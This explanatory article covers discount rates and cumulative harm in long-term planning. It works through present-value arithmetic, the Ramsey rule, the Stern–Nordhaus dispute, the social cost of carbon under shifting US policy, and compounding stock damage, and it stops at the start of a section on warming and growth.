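# Cumulative harm and discounting in long-horizon planning

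## What a planner adds up when it weighs harm now against benefit later

Cumulative harm is damage that builds up over many acts or many years, often from pieces too small to attract much attention on their own. It is a persistent problem in long-term planning, for governments appraising roads, reservoirs and pollution limits, firms putting off maintenance, and fishing authorities setting the season's catch. Most of these planners use some version of the same procedure. They list the costs and benefits of each option, give the later ones less weight, add everything up and choose the option with the highest total. A planner can follow this procedure correctly and still approve, step by step, a course of action that does enormous damage.

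### Turning a stream of consequences into one number

A planner, or optimiser, is any agent, institution or program that picks the option scoring highest on a stated objective. The objective determines whose gains and losses count. A factory owner who maximises profit ignores the smoke that the neighbours breathe. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people whose interests the decision-maker's objective does not count. The horizon is how far ahead the planner counts consequences. With a ten-year horizon, a harm in year eleven has a weight of zero.

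Few consequences are certain, so planners usually work with expected values. They multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. A one-in-ten chance of losing 30, with no loss otherwise, counts as a loss of 3.

Then comes the weighting by date. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the weight on later costs and benefits falls. Each year of delay multiplies the weight by the discount factor, 1/(1 + r), which researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward) call gamma. After t years the weight is 1/(1 + r)^t. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the British Treasury commissioned, put expected benefits minus expected costs on top of the fraction and (1 + r)^t underneath. Adding up the years gives the option's present value:

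PV = N₀ + N₁/(1 + r) + N₂/(1 + r)² + N₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here N₀ is the expected net benefit this year, N₁ next year's, and so on to the horizon.

### Why later years get less weight

It is not obvious that a loss in thirty years should count for less than the same loss today. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compared how biologists, economists and computer scientists justify discounting and found three broad reasons. The first is impatience, which economists call pure time preference when someone gives less weight to wellbeing only because it comes later. The second is the risk of never receiving the reward, because the agent may die or the reward may spoil first. The third is that the same gain may be worth less later. In a growing economy, an extra pound in thirty years goes to someone richer, to whom it matters less.

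HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), guidance for British officials who appraise public projects, sets a discount rate of 3.5% a year, made up of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% because people are expected to be richer in future. Economists call this sum the Ramsey rule. The 2% is based on the assumptions that consumption per person grows by 2% a year and that each 1% of growth reduces the value of an extra pound by about 1%. At 3.5%, a benefit in year 10 keeps 71% of its weight and a benefit in year 30 keeps 36%. Officials remove inflation before they apply the rate.

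These reasons do not apply equally to every kind of consequence. HM Treasury discounted effects on health and life at only 1.5%, leaving out the allowance for rising wealth, because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. The allowance also assumes that later generations will be richer, which a planner cannot take for granted if its own actions are reducing their income.

Impatience, or pure time preference, is the most disputed of the three. The Treasury guidance cited the Stern Review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, for the view that pure time preference is ethically indefensible when a decision irreversibly moves significant wealth from the future to the present. Officials therefore had to appraise any project longer than fifty years twice, once with the 0.5% for impatience and once without it. They used the difference between the results to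 estimate how much wealth was transferred because of impatience alone. Leaving out the 0.5% raises the weight on year 50 by about a quarter, from 0.197 to 0.248.

Freeman and Groom recommended dropping this second calculation, arguing that a present value should express one best view of social welfare. They wanted officials to publish the undiscounted net benefits for each year instead, so that people could debate fairness separately. They also kept the 0.5%, but conceded that some accounts of welfare put it at zero and that there is little good evidence of what society prefers.

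The risk of never receiving a later benefit seems a firmer reason to discount it, because doing so is an expected-value calculation. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% each year, the chance of getting through a century is 37%. But this risk explains little of the impatience observed in experiments. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in people and animals.

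### A benefit of 20 and a harm of 1 a year for ever

Some harms end when the act that causes them ends. Roadworks at night, for example, keep a street's residents awake only while the work lasts. Stock damage depends on a quantity that accumulates from one act to the next, such as a pollutant in groundwater or wear in a bridge, so the damage in a given year depends on earlier actions as well as that year's.

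Suppose that once a year a planner can carry out an act that brings a one-off benefit of 20 and causes a permanent harm of 1 a year, starting the next year. Let H be the present value of that harm and r the discount rate. In a year, the planner will face a loss of 1 followed by the same endless stream of losses, which will then be worth H. So H = (1 + H)/(1 + r), which gives H = 1/r. H is also the shadow price of the damage, which is the present value of all later damage caused by adding one unit to the stock. At a discount rate of 7%, H is 14.3, so the act passes because its benefit exceeds its harm by 5.7. At 3%, H is 33.3, and the act fails by 13.3. The benefit and harm are both worth 20 at 5%, so the act passes only at rates above that.

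The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews US federal regulations for the White House, uses the same arithmetic to compare permanent costs with one-off savings. In its *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, a regulatory cost of $200 million a year forever has a present value of $2.9 billion at a 7% discount rate. A one-off saving of $200 million is equivalent to $14 million a year, the interest it would earn at 7%. By the same conversion, the one-off benefit of 20 is worth 1.4 a year at 7%, which is more than the harm of 1, but only 0.6 a year at 3%.

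A planner that discounts at 7% will therefore carry out the act this year. Next year it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it carries out the act again. If the first act is in year 0, the sequence runs as follows.

| Year | Benefit that year | Harm that year | Net that year | Undiscounted total to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 165 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 210 |
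| 40 | 20 | 40 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | −80 | −3,030 |

The policy looks like a success for two decades. In year 20 the yearly harm grows to equal the yearly benefit, and by year 100 it is five times as large. Stopping the policy then would end the benefits, but a harm of about 100 a year would continue permanently.

Under British guidance, officials are expected to assess how each intervention affects natural capital, such as forests, soils and fisheries. Freeman and Groom support this partly because it helps to prevent "creeping incremental losses". They think that judging whether growth can last requires attention to stocks of wealth as well as yearly flows, and that no change to the discount rate can replace that attention.

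### Two opposite ways to go wrong

A high discount rate hides harm that arrives late. At 7%, the harm of 100 in year 100 enters today's total as about 0.12.

The effect is starkest when a planner can choose the date of a loss. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a rule for gains, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and collect when the two rates meet. For losses the rule is reversed, so the planner postpones a loss for as long as it grows more slowly than the discount rate. Suppose a repair bill of 100 grows by 3% a year and the planner discounts at 7%. Paying next year means paying 103, which is worth 96.3 today, so waiting looks cheaper, and the same is true every year after that. After a century the bill is 1,922, but discounted to the start it is worth only 2.2. Tannira and Bettencourt call endless postponement "seemingly 'rational' but ruinous" and liken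 it to runaway personal or national debt.

A discount rate at or near zero leads to the opposite error. In the reverse of the running example, the planner imposes a one-off harm today to secure a benefit of 1 a year for ever. That benefit is again worth 1/r, so it justifies a present harm of up to 14.3 at 7%, 33.3 at 3%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. At zero, with no end to the horizon, the sum has no limit, and the planner will accept any finite harm now for the smallest permanent gain. A single distant benefit has a similar effect. A benefit of 1,000 due in a century can, if it arrives, outweigh a present harm of about 1 at 7%, 52 at 3% and very nearly 1,000 at zero.

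Discounting by itself therefore counts against sacrifice now for gain later, contrary to the common impression that it justifies imposing hardship today for a better future. If a planner makes people suffer now for abundance in fifty years, the total benefit will outweigh the harm only with a low discount rate or a very large promised benefit.

Several stakeholders worried that the size of Britain's discount rate "unfairly undermines" schemes whose benefits lie well in the future, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*. The government has since cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. Freeman's employer, the University of York (2026), says the old rate often favoured projects with short-term returns.

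Refusing the act in the running example is a sacrifice of this kind, because the planner would give up 20 today to spare its successors a loss of 1 a year. At a 7% discount rate, the sacrifice does not look worthwhile, so the planner goes ahead with the damaging act.

### Mistakes, and weights that other people reject

The planner that discounts at 7% has made no mistake by its own standard. Each act yields a surplus worth 5.7 in the year it takes place, and an endless yearly series of these surpluses is worth about 87 today. The planner would still approve the policy if it were shown the whole table, including the row for year 100. Anyone who finds the result intolerable therefore has to object to the discount weights.

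Governments disagree about discount rates. OIRA uses 7% for its accounts under the executive order, but notes that Circular A-4, the general US guidance on cost-benefit analysis, requires calculations at both 3% and 7%. In the running example, the two rates give opposite answers. The journal article *Circular A-4* (2025) explains that a 2023 revision of the circular set a central rate of 2% and replaced the 7% rate with another way of handling the return on capital. At 2%, the act fails by 30. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the Office of Management and Budget rescinded the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. The official standing of an act like this one could therefore have changed twice in two years, even though its effects stayed the same.

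A high discount rate doesn't prove that a planner is reasoning badly. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that when hazards are severe, favouring the present is a rational response to circumstances rather than a character defect. But hazards and growth are matters of fact, so a planner can be mistaken about them in a way that it can't be about its own impatience. The British rate, for example, assumed 2% growth, the average for 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom judged that figure out of date and recommended 1.5%.

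A planner can also make mistakes in the numerator, which holds the costs and benefits themselves. Freeman and Groom recommend assuming, as a default, that the value of what ecosystems provide rises in line with incomes. Suppose the harm in the running example is the loss of part of a wetland, and incomes grow by 2% a year. The yearly harm from the first act is then 1, 1.02, 1.04 and so on, with a present value of 1/(r − 0.02), which is 20 when r is 7%. The first act breaks even, and every later one fails because its harm starts at a higher level. A planner that accepts the rising values but leaves them out of the calculation would approve the whole series, and correcting this mistake requires no argument about the discount rate.

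Whether a planner makes an error by leaving out an externality depends on its objective. A firm whose objective is profit calculates correctly when it ignores harm to the villages downstream, whatever one thinks of that objective. A ministry responsible for the whole population makes an error if it ignores the same harm. Better information about the harm should change the ministry's decision, but it will not change the firm's unless someone alters what the firm has to count.

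The running example is an easy case because each act does the same known harm. Damage often compounds, so that the hundredth act does far more harm than the first, and a planner that judges each act separately can miss their combined effect. When outcomes are uncertain, a huge distant benefit may dominate the expected value even if it is very unlikely, and a small yearly risk becomes a near certainty if the planner takes it for long enough. Large projects have gone ahead on forecasts that left out or misjudged their main costs. A program that learns only from quick feedback may never encounter the late harm.

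## How discounting shrinks the later part of a lasting harm

The harm in the running example lasts for ever at full strength. Most harms fade, and the speed at which they fade decides how much the choice of discount rate matters. Suppose an act does harm D next year, and the harm then shrinks by a fraction a every year, so that a is 0.5 for a harm that halves annually and 0 for a permanent one. Its present value H follows from the same reasoning as for a permanent harm, except that the stream still to come after a year is worth only (1 − a)H:

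H = (D + (1 − a)H)/(1 + r), and therefore H = D/(r + a).

The denominator includes the sum of the fading rate and the discount rate, so the larger rate accounts for most of the reduction in present value. The present values below are for a first-year harm of 1.

| Harm fades each year by | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 3% | r = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
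| 1% | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0 (permanent) | 100 | 50 | 33.3 | 14.3 |

Cutting the discount rate from 7% to 1% adds 12% to the present value of a harm that halves each year, but it multiplies the present value of a permanent harm by seven. In the running example, the act has a one-off benefit of 20. A harm that fades by more than 5% a year totals less than 20 even without discounting, so the act passes at any discount rate. If the harm fades by 1% a year, the act passes only at rates above 4%.

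At a high discount rate, the later part of a lasting harm adds little to its present value. The years after year 50 account for 61% of a permanent harm's present value at a rate of 1%, 37% at 2% and 3% at 7%. The same goes for lasting benefits. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021), a review of research on public discount rates, opens with the Roman aqueduct at Segovia, which carried water for over 1,800 years. If the water was worth the same every year, a planner discounting at 3% would have attributed 95% of the aqueduct's present value to its first century.

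Carbon dioxide is close to the permanent case. Millner and Heal cite climate research in which the warming from a pulse of emissions peaks after about ten years and is still at 80% of that peak after a hundred years. The warming therefore fades by roughly 0.25% a year, far below any discount rate that governments normally use, so nearly all the shrinking comes from r. This is one reason economists have argued most about discounting when the subject was climate.

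### Impatience, growth and the value of an extra pound

The Ramsey rule, which gave the British Treasury its 3.5%, grew out of a 1928 paper on saving by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey. Its general form is

r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. So when consumption grows by 2% a year, the value of an extra pound falls by about 2% a year if η is 1, and by about 4% if η is 2.

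The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, which called for aggressive action on climate. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Stern set pure time preference at 0.1% and projected growth of 1.3% a year. With an η of 1, the rate is 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2007 with a baseline rate of 5.5%, of which 1.5 points were pure time preference. An η of 2 and growth of 2% a year would account for the other four points: 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%.

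A loss of 100 a century from now is worth 24.9 today at Stern's discount rate of 1.4% and 0.47 at Nordhaus's rate of 5.5%, a ratio of more than fifty. Nordhaus attributed the gap between his moderate advice and Stern's to the discount rate, not to any disagreement about climate science. The two rates also give opposite results in the running example, where the act passes by 1.8 at Nordhaus's rate and fails by 51 at Stern's.

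Impatience accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 points between the two discount rates. The other 2.7 come from the growth term, which combines a forecast (how rich later people will be) with a moral judgement (how much less a rich person's loss matters). Someone who cares a great deal about inequality will choose a high η. If growth continues, they will therefore discount climate damage more heavily, because the victims will be richer than the people who pay to protect them. If later people turn out poorer, the same concern lowers the discount rate. With ρ at 0.1%, η at 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the rate is −1.9%, so a later loss counts for more than an equal present one.

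Christian Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (2017) argues that the passage of time is a poor stand-in for rising wealth when the worst costs of climate change are at stake. The growth term suits a small loss of income to someone richer than we are, but not a loss to a family that stays poor while the average rises. It does not suit a death either, which is why the British Treasury leaves it out when valuing health and life. With an η of 2 and average growth of 2%, the growth term alone divides a loss in year 100 by 52. If the people who bear that loss are no richer than those who could have prevented it, then by its own standard the planner has understated the harm by a factor of 52, because its η gives no reason to discount their loss. The term is also unsuitable for a catastrophe that ends growth, or for damage that lowers growth year by year.

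### The case against impatience, and what it would demand

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later wellbeing less weight, and Robert Solow saw "no excuse for treating generations unequally". The argument against doing so is that a pain is just as severe if it happens later, and nobody chooses when to be born. According to the Cato Institute essay, with pure time preference of 1.5% and no growth, a person's wellbeing fifty years from now counts for about half as much as ours, and in three hundred years for about 1%. The economists Christian Gollier and James Hammitt have likened discounting people according to when they live to racism or sexism.

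Some replies defend partiality. Beckerman and Hepburn, in a 2007 paper on the ethics of the Stern Review, pointed out that parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and nations more about citizens than about foreigners. On this view, caring less about more distant descendants is not necessarily wrong. But this partiality hardly supports a constant yearly rate. At 1.5% a year, a person living in three hundred years counts for less than a quarter as much as one living in two hundred, though both are equally strangers to us.

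More economists have objected to what equal treatment would require of the present. Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023) explain the worry in *Discounting the Distant Future*, a commentary on American climate policy. If investment makes resources grow and every generation counts the same, maximising the total can mean that each generation impoverishes itself for the next, so nobody ever enjoys the proceeds. Tjalling Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Ramsey himself conceded that his model required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

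A simple model economy shows how much saving a low discount rate can require. Suppose investment always earns 4% a year, however much people have already invested, and all growth comes from saving. A planner following the Ramsey rule keeps saving until its discount rate equals the return, so ρ + η × g = 4%. Growth, g, equals the share of income saved times 4%, so the best share to save is (4% − ρ)/(η × 4%). With the Stern Review's values, a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 1, society should save 97.5% of its income, while actual saving worldwide is closer to a quarter. The economist Partha Dasgupta used a calculation of this kind to criticize the review.

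More impatience would lower the share saved, but so would other changes. Raising ρ to 1.5% in this economy cuts the share to 62.5%. Leaving ρ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 cuts it to 49%, without counting anyone for less because of their date of birth. Returns that fall as investment grows would also lower it. The saving problem is therefore a weaker argument for impatience than it looks. Kenneth Arrow, another Nobel laureate, nevertheless concluded from it that the present generation may give itself extra weight. He found the principle of equal treatment reasonable but thought it clashed with a very strong intuition against demanding such sacrifices of any generation.

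The objection is also weaker when the planner is deciding whether to cause harm. High saving makes successors richer at our expense, while the act in the running example makes them poorer for our benefit. Many people would say that our duty not to harm others is stronger than our duty to enrich them. Present-value calculations leave out this distinction because they give a loss of 1 and a forgone gain of 1 the same weight.

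### Reading the rate off markets

Many economists would like to avoid these moral questions by using interest rates. The idea works best in an imaginary economy where people can buy every good for delivery at any future date. Millner and Heal show that everyone in that economy would trade until their willingness to swap present goods for future ones matched the market price. If the right to one unit of consumption in year t costs p today, the common discount rate is (1/p)^(1/t) − 1. For example, if a unit delivered in thirty years costs 0.41 today, the rate is 3%. Under perfect competition this is also the return on investment, so a government that used a lower rate would replace better projects with worse ones.

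The Cato Institute essay illustrates the argument about displaced investment with numbers. Suppose that spending $10 trillion today would prevent $100 trillion of climate damage in a century. At a 2% discount rate, the damage has a present value of about $14 trillion, so prevention is worth the money. At 3%, the present value is only about $5 trillion, less than prevention would cost. If the $10 trillion were invested at 3% instead, it would grow to more than $190 trillion over the century, enough to compensate the victims and leave a large surplus.

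That reasoning depends on somebody investing the $10 trillion, leaving it alone for a hundred years and handing it to the people harmed. Heal and colleagues think it "strains credulity" that the victims will really be compensated. If nobody does this, the calculation shows only that the winners could have compensated the losers. The return also can't be checked against a market, because active securities markets reach a few decades ahead at most. And people not yet born cannot trade, so their preferences don't affect prices.

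Even the interest rates that do exist mostly reflect how people spread spending over their own lives, not what one generation owes another. It isn't obvious whether to correct them up or down. Including future people would lower the rate, but the Cato Institute essay notes that today's poor, who have little to save and need money now, also have little influence on interest rates, and including them would raise it. People who trust market data also disagree about the rate. The essay reports that Nordhaus has recently preferred 4.5% and the Biden administration 2%, starting from the same US Treasury yields.

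Heal and colleagues cite a survey in which only 5% of discounting experts thought market data alone was sufficient for long-run policy. The experts' answers implied values for a payoff a century away that differed by a factor of 500,000, about the same as the difference between using annual discount rates of zero and 14%.

### From one ton of carbon to a dollar figure

The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the later damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. It is a shadow price, like H in the running example. US agencies have used such estimates since 2008 to value the emissions that a regulation prevents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

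Researchers use a chain of models to put a dollar value on the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. They begin with projections of population, income and emissions over the coming centuries. A climate model converts the emissions into temperatures, and a damage function converts the temperatures into economic losses. The researchers then run the chain again with slightly more carbon dioxide in one year and subtract the first result from the second. The difference, scaled to a single ton, is a long series of small yearly losses. They discount each loss to its value in the year of emission and add them up.

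In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%. Cutting the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% multiplied the cost by 2.8. The fading-harm formula, with carbon's fade of 0.25% a year, would predict a factor of only 1.6. The yearly damage from a ton evidently does not fade with the warming it causes. As the economy grows, there is more to damage, and each further bit of warming tends to do more harm than the last. A harm that grew by 1% a year would fit better, since 1/(r − 0.01) triples when r falls from 2.5% to 1.5%. In these models, economic growth makes later losses larger in dollars but also reduces the weight given to each dollar.

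According to the Cato Institute essay, the official US estimate of the social cost of carbon was $42 a ton under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term, $51 under President Biden in 2021 and $190 in 2023. The $51 estimate used a discount rate of 3%, and the essay attributes most of the later increase to the switch to 2%. At 3%, the new model's estimate is still above $51, but much closer to it.

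In June 2023, Heal and colleagues criticised how EPA had arrived at the discount rate for estimates it released in late 2022. EPA had fitted a simple model of consumer preferences to past yields on ten-year Treasury bonds and extended it hundreds of years ahead, letting the rate vary with projected growth. Heal and colleagues objected that people are more impatient about the near future than about the distant one, so a model fitted to ten-year bonds may overstate long-run rates. They added that infinitely many models of preferences fit the same prices when some markets are missing, and that EPA's model poorly explains the returns on riskier assets, which the agency had left out.

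Their deeper complaint was that EPA had made an ethical choice that looked like a measurement. They sympathised with the agency, which has to defend its numbers in court, where data are easier to defend than moral judgements. But they wanted officials to admit the disagreement and use an explicit procedure for combining views. One such procedure is Millner and Heal's model of repeated voting, which selects the median opinion on pure time preference. Among the surveyed experts the median was 0.5%, the same as the British Treasury's allowance for impatience. The Cato Institute essay, which is much less supportive of climate regulation, agrees that officials and researchers have passed off moral choices as science, and also suggests 0.5% as a possible compromise. At that rate, wellbeing in fifty years keeps 78% of its weight and wellbeing in three hundred years keeps 22%.

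### American policy in late 2026

The second Trump administration has largely stopped calculating the cost of greenhouse gas emissions. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the working group that had produced the federal estimates. In a White House memorandum, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies that the occasions for putting a dollar value on these emissions would be "few to none". Where a statute requires an analysis, agencies are to count only effects within the United States, unless the law demands more, and to use the discount rates from the 2003 version of Circular A-4.

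The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* describes that circular's 3% rate as society's rate of time preference and its 7% rate as the average pre-tax return on private capital. The 3% came from the average inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year Treasury bonds between 1973 and 2003. Yields have since averaged closer to 2%, which prompted the short-lived 2023 revision.

Estimates of climate damage depend on both the discount rate and whether they include damage abroad, and the two effects are easy to confuse. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compared estimates of the climate benefits of EPA's 2024 carbon standards for power plants. EPA estimated $270 billion, counting damage worldwide and discounting at 2%. Counting only domestic damage and discounting at 3% to 7% reduced the estimate to between $1.23 billion and $7.3 billion. Raising the rate from 2% to 3% cannot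 explain most of the drop to $7.3 billion. Even the whole difference between $51 and $190 a ton is less than a factor of four, while $270 billion is 37 times $7.3 billion. Most of the rest must come from leaving out damage to people abroad.

EPA has gone further and given the damage no dollar value. In February 2026 the agency rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. Officials advertised savings of $1.3 trillion, but *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald, 2026) points out that this figure leaves out all of the standards' benefits. By one of the agency's own calculations, the repeal could cost billions. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that EPA's analyses found net benefits from adopting the vehicle standards in 2024, but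 also from repealing them in 2026 in three of four scenarios. The 2026 analysis also left out the health effects of other air pollutants.

The agency next repealed most of the 2024 standards for power plants, on September 14, 2026, with effect from November 16. EPA (2026) put the savings at up to $310 billion, and *Environmental Protection Agency*, a report to Congress by the government's auditors at GAO, gives the agency's present-value figure as $160 billion. When EPA first proposed the repeal, its analysis did not put a dollar value on the added climate damage, E&E News reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. Economists at the research institute Resources for the Future did include that damage, and their modelling suggests that the costs of the repeal could exceed its benefits by about $1.5 trillion, before counting dirtier air, according to the institute's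 *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued to stop the repeal, as Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) announced in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*. Some states are still interested in the social cost of carbon. Pope (2026) reported in October, in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, that the Virginia governor's new energy plan includes language on it.

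Clark's memorandum justifies leaving the number out by warning that setting highly uncertain dollar figures against concrete costs would mislead the public and lead to bad decisions. EPA likewise calls the possible health harms "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" to attribute to American power plants. The uncertainty is real, as the swings in the official figure show. But leaving a harm out of a sum has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is lower than any finite discount rate would make it. If the administration accepts that the damage is probably above zero, omitting it is a mistake by the administration's own standard, and a different mistake from choosing a high rate.

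### When nobody knows the right rate

Clark lists the choice of discount rate among the uncertainties that make a dollar figure too unreliable to use. The economist Martin Weitzman had shown in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that a planner can include this uncertainty in the calculation, which gives the distant future more weight.

Suppose the right discount rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability, and never changes. A planner that maximises expected value has to average the weights the two rates give each future year, rather than use the average rate of 4%, because present values depend on the weights.

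| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Single rate that gives the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.137 | under 0.001 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

After a century, the 7% possibility contributes almost nothing to the average weight, which is about half the weight at 1%. The equivalent rate therefore falls towards the lowest rate that the planner thinks possible. In year 100, the average weight is more than nine times the weight from discounting at the average rate of 4%. A permanent harm of 1 a year has a present value of 57 instead of 25. Britain's Treasury has for years used a declining schedule, which starts at 3.5%, falls to 3% after year 30 and declines further in later years.

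The equivalent rate declines with distance only if the uncertainty about the true rate lasts. If the rate were drawn afresh each year, with equal chances of 1% and 7%, high and low years would average out and the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9% for every future year. The discounting of distant years is also very sensitive to the lowest rate considered possible. If a planner gives a rate of zero a one-in-ten chance, the weight on any year never falls below 0.1, and the present value of a permanent harm becomes infinite.

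In 2004, Christian Gollier considered a planner who carries today's money forward to the date of the harm, instead of discounting the harm to today, and averages the results across the possible rates. Over a century, £1 grows to £2.70 at 1% and £868 at 7%. The average is £435, which corresponds to a rate of about 6.3%. The highest rate dominates this average, so the equivalent rate rises as the harm gets further away. Gollier and Weitzman showed in 2010 that the two methods agree once the planner allows for how much an extra pound is worth in each scenario and adjusts its spending accordingly. The long-run rate should then decline towards its lowest possible value.

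Weitzman's averaging also treats the right rate as an unknown fact, such as the future return on capital. But much of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus was about values, and no event will reveal which of them had the correct η, so averaging over moral views needs a separate defence. Millner and Heal reviewed several different methods for combining such views and found that they recommend very low long-run rates for risk-free payoffs.

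A declining schedule can also make a planner reverse its own decisions. Suppose a planner using the weights in the table considers spending 45 in year 50 to prevent a harm of 100 in year 100. Discounted to today, the spending costs 45 × 0.321 = 14.4 and prevents harm worth 18.5, so the planner approves it. If officials in year 50 restart the schedule from their own date, the spending costs 45 and the harm, now fifty years away, is worth only 32.1, so they cancel the spending. Cancelling would be right if they had learned in the meantime that the true rate was 7%. If they have learned nothing new, they are being time-inconsistent and will allow a harm that the original plan would have prevented.

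## Damage that compounds, from pollution stocks to harvested populations

The harm an act does often depends on how many similar acts came before it, though so far we have treated it as constant. A tonne of fertiliser run-off does little harm to a clean lake but a great deal to one already nearly overgrown with algae. Killing a hundred whales matters more when a thousand remain than when a hundred thousand do. A planner can estimate such harms correctly only by keeping track of the damage already done.

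### The stock equation

Next year's stock is whatever survives of this year's, plus new additions:

S(t+1) = (1 − a) × S(t) + E(t)

Here S is the stock, a is the fraction that disappears each year and E is the year's additions. If E stays constant, the stock rises until the yearly loss, a × S, equals E. It then stays at E/a, its steady state.

Suppose a factory discharges 10 tonnes of a pollutant a year into a lake that flushes out 10% of its contents annually. The stock settles at 100 tonnes and gets halfway there in about seven years. If the lake flushes out only 1% a year, the stock settles at 1,000 tonnes and takes 69 years to get halfway. The two lakes are hard to tell apart early on, since they hold 19 and 19.9 tonnes after two years.

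If nothing disappears, as in the running example, constant additions make the stock grow forever. Carbon dioxide comes close to this case because its warming fades by only about 0.25% a year. At that rate, constant emissions would take more than 270 years to produce half of their eventual warming. Ending the additions doesn't remove the existing stock. Past emissions have committed the planet to higher temperatures and sea levels, according to *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate impacts* (2026), an announcement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK).

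### When each unit does more harm than the last

Economists call damage convex when each further unit does more harm than the one before. If damage equals the square of the stock, for example, one unit causes damage of 1, ten units cause 100, and 100 units cause 10,000. A planner that assumes every unit does as much harm as the first would estimate the damage from 100 units at 100, a hundredth of the true figure.

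Multiplying the latest unit's marginal damage by the number of units also gives the wrong total. The hundredth unit raises the damage from 9,801 to 10,000, so its marginal damage is 199, and 100 units at 199 each come to 19,900, almost twice the actual total. The planner has to add up the marginal damage of each unit, or compare total damage with and without the whole programme. The social cost of carbon is a marginal figure, so it suits a single regulation better than a programme large enough to change the path of warming.

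If the yearly harm in the running example is the square of the number of acts so far, the first act still adds 1 a year and passes at a discount rate of 7%. The second raises the yearly harm from 1 to 4. The extra 3 a year has a present value of 42.9, more than twice the one-off benefit of 20, so a planner that measures marginal damage stops after one act. It would take the second act only at a discount rate above 15%. A planner that keeps using the first act's figure continues, which is a mistake by its own standard, and after 100 acts it faces a harm of 10,000 a year in return for a yearly benefit of 20.

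Damage can also level off. Once a lake is dead, more pollution does it little further harm, so a planner that assumes every unit does as much harm as the first will overstate the total.

### The growth of the harm against the discount rate

Even a single act can do a harm that grows, as when a crack in a dam widens or an invasive plant spreads. Let D be the harm next year and g the rate at which it grows each year after that. (In the Ramsey rule, g stood for the growth of consumption.) The present value H follows as it did for a fading harm, except that the stream still to come after a year is now worth (1 + g)H:

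H = (D + (1 + g)H)/(1 + r), and therefore H = D/(r − g).

The following present values are for a first-year harm of 1.

| Harm grows each year by | r = 3% | r = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| 1% | 50 | 16.7 |
| 2% | 100 | 20 |
| 4% | no finite sum | 33.3 |
| 6% | no finite sum | 100 |
| 7% | no finite sum | no finite sum |

At a discount rate of 7%, the act in the running example passes only if its harm grows by less than 2% a year. If the harm grows at the discount rate or faster, each year adds at least as much to the discounted total as the year before, so the total grows without limit.

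No real harm grows forever, because there is only so much to damage, but it can grow for a long time before it levels off. If a harm grows by 7% a year until it is a thousand times its original size and then stays there, its present value at a 7% discount rate is about 110 times the first year's harm. That is nearly eight times the present value of a harm that stays at its original size.

When a harm grows over time, the distant future can also matter even at a high discount rate. At a discount rate of 7%, the years after year 50 account for 63% of the present value of a harm that grows by 6% a year, compared with 3% for a constant harm.

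Convex damage makes the condition easier to meet. If damage is the square of the stock and the stock grows by 3.5% a year, the damage grows by 7.1%. A stock growing at half the discount rate is therefore enough to make the discounted sum infinite.

A harm's growth rate is hard to measure in time to act on it. A harm that starts at 1 and grows by 5% a year reaches 1.55 in its tenth year, while one that grows by 6% reaches 1.69. Noisy data could easily hide this 9% difference, but if both harms keep growing indefinitely, the second has twice the present value of the first at a discount rate of 7%.

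### Does warming lower output, or its growth?

Climate economists have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. For more than a decade they have disagreed about whether higher temperatures reduce the level of a country's output or the rate at which it grows.

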